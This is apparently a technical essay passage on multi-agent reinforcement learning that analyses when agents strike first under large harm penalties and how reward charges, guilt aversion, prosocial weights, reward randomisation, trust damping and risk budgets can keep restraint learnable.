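Researchers could run the same test on language models, with each encounter described in text and an elimination penalty that ends the agent's episode and subtracts L. Gallego's results do not answer this question, even though his Cleanup rules include the 50-point fine and temporary removal. His language models had frozen weights and all ten agents ran the same program, so no agent learned from being attacked by a different policy.

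A language model would also start with habits from the text it was trained on, so the experimenter would need to count first strikes before reinforcement learning and again after training at each value of the penalty L. An equal increase at every value would suggest a cause other than fear, such as training that made the model more active in general.

Wording could affect a model's choices as much as the payoffs do. For example, a model might shoot a "rival" but spare a "neighbour" even if the rewards were identical. Half the runs could use neutral names for the actions, such as "press A" and "press B", with the meanings swapped at random. If first strikes also rose with L in these runs, the penalty would be a more likely cause than anything the model had read about combat.

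## Changes to rewards and training that keep restraint learnable

A designer who needs a large penalty for being harmed, but still wants agents to leave harmless co-players alone, can change other parts of the reward, the order of training, or how agents update. These changes can all make restraint easier to learn, but an agent that holds back more often also gives hostile co-players more chances to attack.

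### Charging for a first strike

The simplest change is to make attackers pay. Suppose a food gatherer loses K points whenever it strikes a harmless co-player. Striking one then yields −K instead of 0, so if a strike always works (σ = 0), the strike threshold becomes

$$q^*=\frac{1+K}{1+K+L}$$

With a penalty of 99, a charge of 10 raises the threshold from 0.01 to 0.10. But the charge has to grow with the penalty L. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 takes a charge of L − 1, almost as large as the penalty.

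The formula applies only if the designer knows which co-players were harmless, for example because the designer scripted them. When co-players are learning too, the reward can depend only on whether they have already attacked. If every first strike is penalized, including those that stop a hostile co-player, the threshold becomes (1 + K)/(1 + L). At K = 10 this is 0.11, close to the threshold under the original rule. At K = 99 the agent never strikes first, whereas under the original rule it would strike if the chance of hostility were above 50%.

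Hostile co-players benefit from either rule. If 5% of co-players are hostile and the penalty is 99, an agent with a charge of 10 holds back and averages −4 points per encounter. Without the charge, it would strike everyone and average 0. The charge protects the harmless 95% but leaves the agent worse off.

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, make the charge depend on the harm done. Their agent estimates what its partner expects to earn and loses θ points for every point by which the partner falls short. If a food gatherer thinks its co-player expects 1 point, hitting it costs θ(1 + L), so the charge grows with the penalty automatically. With θ at 0.1 and L at 99, the charge is 10. (*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) has a similar rule that charges an agent only if its risky choice actually turns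 out badly for its partner, so a shot that missed would cost nothing.)

Guilt can also keep an agent cooperating when its partner does not. In one of the stag hunts that Nguyen and colleagues used, each agent earned 20 if both hunted hare, while an agent that hunted stag alone earned 0 and its partner earned 30. They set θ, the weight on guilt, to 200. If the partner came to expect 30, an agent that switched to hare would earn 20 but incur a guilt penalty of 2,000, because its partner would get 10 less than expected. The agent would therefore keep hunting stag alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested the agents with copies of themselves and with simple adaptive partners, which would not reveal this problem.

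### Counting the co-player's reward

Another option is to give the agent a share of its co-player's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

$$U_i=(1-\alpha)R_i+\alpha R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the agent's own reward and $R_j$ is its co-player's. The prosocial weight α is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that counts both equally. If a strike always works and mutual strikes are worth 0 to both, the food gatherers' payoffs become:

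| Outcome | Agent's own reward | Co-player's reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the agent strikes | 0 | −L | −αL |
| Only the co-player strikes | −L | 0 | −(1 − α)L |
| Both strike | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Striking a harmless co-player now gives up 1 + αL, and striking a hostile one saves (1 − α)L. The threshold is therefore

$$q^*=\frac{1+\alpha L}{1+L}$$

| Prosocial weight | L = 9 | L = 99 | L = 999 |
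|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

As the penalty grows, the threshold approaches α instead of zero. If two agents both have α = 0.5, the threshold never falls below one half, so agents that start by striking half the time learn to hold back, however large the penalty is.

Sharing rewards works here because the co-player also has a large penalty for being hit. If the co-player lost only its food when hit, the threshold at α = 0.5 and L = 99 would be just 0.02. Sharing rewards can encourage attacks when the attacker gains more than the victim loses. In the version of Agar.io without a penalty for lost mass, agents with fully shared rewards learned to let each other eat them.

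A hostile co-player can exploit a prosocial agent under a wide range of conditions. If 30% of approaches are hostile and the penalty is 99, an agent with α = 0.5 holds back and loses an average of 29 points per encounter, while a selfish agent would strike and lose nothing.

### One prosocial agent or several

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in a stag hunt, raising α, the weight an agent puts on the other agent's reward, for either agent enlarges the set of starting points from which learning reaches the better outcome. If either agent's α is high enough, learning leads only to that outcome. For the food gatherers, however, α would have to be 1, which means the agent ignores its own reward completely. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly consider weights up to 0.5, because a more selfless agent may learn a policy that is bad for itself and for the pair.

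The small-step gradient model used earlier for selfish agents shows how much one prosocial agent can help. If the agents' starting probabilities of holding back are uniformly random, the share of starts that lead to mutual restraint is:

| Harm penalty | Both selfish | One with α = 0.5 | Both with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 72% | 88% |
| 9 | 2% | 21% | 60% |
| 99 | 0.02% | 13% | 51% |

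In their two-player matrix experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. The model also predicts that one can make a large difference, but that two help much more than one when the penalty is large. Their learners updated differently from those in the model, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

One agent has less influence in a larger group. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. Making the central agent of a star-shaped network prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone cooperated. When all five agents were connected to each other, making one prosocial had little effect.

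In another five-player game, each player chose an effort level, and the lowest level determined what everyone received. The group coordinated poorly even when all five players were prosocial. Similarly, an armed group may need every member to show restraint, since one attacker can make waiting dangerous for the rest.

The grid games gave mixed results too. Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest, where an agent that waits for plants to mature makes it easy for the other to learn to wait. It helped little in the grid stag hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. The nearest agent often touched the stag alone by accident and lost points, so it learned to stay away even if it was prosocial. When both agents were prosocial, the agent not being chased also had a reason to join the hunt, because its partner's losses also lowered its own reward.

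Prosocial rewards can also slow learning, because a co-player's reward mostly adds noise when the agent has little influence over it. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that a selfish agent does better if its partner cannot adapt.

### Learning restraint before the penalty applies

Tang and colleagues change the reward only temporarily, in a method they call reward randomisation. They write the reward as a few events with a weight on each, draw random sets of weights, and train a pair of agents under each set. They then test every pair in the original game, keep the best one, and train it further with the original reward.

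In a matrix stag hunt, reward randomization draws each of the four payoffs at random between −1 and 1 for each training run. N such runs provably find the better outcome with probability at least 1 − 0.6^N, which is over 99% for ten runs. This guarantee does not depend on the size of the original penalty, because the random payoffs are drawn independently of it. By contrast, a related theorem on ordinary training implies that ten restarts with a payoff of −100 for cooperating alone would find the better outcome at most 18% of the time.

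One test of the method used Monster-Hunt, the grid game where agents can catch a monster together or play safe by eating apples. One useful set of weights kept the reward for a joint catch, made apples worthless, and replaced the 2-point penalty for meeting the monster alone with a 2-point reward. With these weights, pairs sometimes learned to wait together in a corner for the monster, and sometimes learned the best strategy, which is to meet and then chase it. After further training with the original reward, the full method always produced the best strategy. Ordinary policy gradient, shared rewards and several exploration methods all earned less.

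In the tested version of Escalation, an agent left alone on the lit square loses 0.9 points for every step the agents have taken together so far. When this penalty was set to zero, the agents learned the best strategy, which was to keep going together, and they needed no further training with the original reward.

This suggests training the food gatherers in two stages. The designer could first set the harm penalty to 0. Striking would then lose an agent food without preventing any loss, so the agents would learn to hold back. The designer could then restore the penalty to 99, and the agents would keep holding back as long as each attacked in fewer than 1% of encounters.

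However, the schedule only starts the agents in the basin of attraction for restraint and doesn't enlarge it. A co-player that attacked in 2% of encounters would make striking the better choice again, and so would random exploration if enough of the shots hit. Agents that first trained without a penalty would also have had no incentive to learn to dodge. The selection step favours pairs that do well together, but it doesn't test how either agent would treat a hostile agent it hasn't met.

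Reward randomisation takes many training runs and requires the designer to know which events matter. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022) remove the need for that knowledge in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*. They train one policy after another and reward each for behaving differently whenever it becomes too similar to an earlier one. In Escalation, their second policy always cooperated. In Monster-Hunt, they found the joint chase within 20 policies, but only when they also rewarded agents for reaching situations with unfamiliar rewards.

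### Damping updates from an unpredictable partner

Ganguly and colleagues leave the reward alone and change how strongly the agent reacts to it. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner cooperates, and calculates a "trust factor":

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1+\beta\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

After cooperating, the agent multiplies its update by τ. It leaves the update unchanged after playing safe, since the safe payoff doesn't depend on the partner. τ is lowest when the partner cooperates half the time. With β at 1, that minimum is 0.8.

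The effect of damping depends on what the agent compares each reward with. If it uses its current average reward, damping makes the update smaller but never reverses it, so the agent needs just as much trust to cooperate as before. If it uses an average over past rewards, damping helps an agent that has been earning high rewards to keep cooperating through a period of low ones.

In their stag hunt, an agent used to earning 5 points per round would keep learning to cooperate as long as its partner cooperated at least 63% of the time, instead of the usual 70%. The effect would last only until the agent's average caught up. Their formula gives a limit of 68%, but their table lists 58%.

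When β is low, the method barely weakens an agent's reaction to rare attacks that carry large penalties. If a co-player attacks in 1% of encounters, its behavior is almost perfectly predictable, so the trust factor at β = 1 is 0.99. The agent then reacts to a 99-point loss almost as strongly as before. Halving that reaction would take a β of about 100, and the researchers' upper bound on the training data needed grows in proportion to $e^{\beta}$.

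Against a randomly varying opponent, agents with β = 1 hunted stag more than 92% of the time, compared with at most about 75% for ordinary PPO. This may not have benefited the agents, since hare was the better choice if the opponent favoured neither action. A hostile partner could also exploit their persistence, but the experiments included only noisy partners.

### A budget for trust

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) limits how much an agent can lose to a hostile partner. The limit is based on the average reward that the agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. The agent has a budget, called risk capital, for how far it may fall below that guarantee. The budget grows when the agent gets more than the guarantee and shrinks when it gets less, so the agent cooperates more with partners that cooperate in return.

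They tested this in 100 rounds of a stag hunt with payoffs R = 1, T = 0.75, P = 0.25 and S = 0. Always defecting guarantees 25 points. The agents' average scores were:

| Agent | Partner that always defects | Copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 0.13 | 99.53 |
| Risk capital, starting budget 0 | 24.85 | 27.02 |
| Risk capital, starting budget 1 | 24.60 | 73.36 |

With no starting budget, the agent was safe but hardly cooperated with its own copy. A starting budget of 1 lowered its score against the hostile partner by a quarter of a point and raised its score with the copy by 46 points.

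A large harm penalty uses up the budget quickly. A food gatherer that can guarantee itself 0 by striking risks 99 points whenever it holds back. With a budget of 1 point, it can hold back in about 1% of encounters. If its co-player is always harmless, each peaceful encounter adds 1 point to the budget, and the agent would need about 460 encounters on average before it could always hold back. With a penalty of 9, it would need about 21.

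Until then, the agent would shoot its harmless co-player in most encounters, and a co-player that learns would be unlikely to stay harmless. In a stag hunt, an agent can build trust slowly without hurting anyone because the safe action is to forage alone, whereas here the safe action is a first strike. The method suits the food gatherers better if they can leave, because an agent with a small budget could then keep away.

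Roman and colleagues point out two other limits. The designer has to know the guaranteed reward, which is hard to calculate in a large game. The agent may also accept an unfair share if its partner leaves it only slightly more than the guarantee.

### Withdrawing restraint

Other methods let the agent cooperate until its partner gives it a reason to stop. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) compared such a policy with unconditional cooperation. In the game Coins, new learners exploited a partner that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with one that tracked how much their behaviour reduced its reward and defected in response. Tracking lost reward was also more stable than treating every unexpected action as a defection. In a shooting game, it would let the agent overlook a stray shot that missed.

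In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to sharing rewards. Their agent gives part of its reward to co-players, with more for those whose actions seem to have helped it and less for unfriendly ones.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that doesn't need to see its co-player's reward, because it estimates that reward by applying its own value function with the roles swapped. The agent learns a cooperative policy that adds this estimate to its own value and a defecting policy that subtracts it, then switches between them depending on how its co-player behaves. One such agent could lead an ordinary learner to cooperate in two-player games.

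Switching policies carries a particular risk when agents are armed, because an agent that mistook an accident for hostility would switch to a policy under which harming its co-player counts as a gain. With a weight of 0.1 and a penalty of 99, hitting the co-player would count as a loss of 9.9 points under the cooperative policy and a gain of 9.9 under the defecting one.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative. This works if the agent survives the first attack. An agent removed for 25 steps can return and defend itself, but if the first hit eliminates it permanently, it can't act on that evidence.

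### Tests where agents could attack

In most experiments on these methods, agents could not attack. Instead of cooperating, they could forage, hunt hare or leave a partner alone on a square. Tang and colleagues, however, tested reward randomisation and shared rewards in Agar.io, where one agent could eat the other. Penalties for attackers also exist in combat games, such as the friendly-fire penalty that Selmonaj and colleagues used, but there the agents knew who their teammates were.

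One of the Territory: Rooms tests in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* would show whether a hostile co-player can exploit restraint. It puts eight agents that trained together with one aggressor from another population. The designers expect a group that divides the land fairly to do much worse if it has forgotten how to defend itself.

Penalizing first strikes leaves agents free to fire back, but if every agent learns to hold back, none of them gets practice at responding to an attack. Adding a few scripted attackers during training would give them that practice, but it would also make hostility more likely. With a penalty of 99 for being harmed and 10 for striking a harmless co-player, the designer would have to keep hostile approaches below 10% of all approaches for holding back to remain the better choice.
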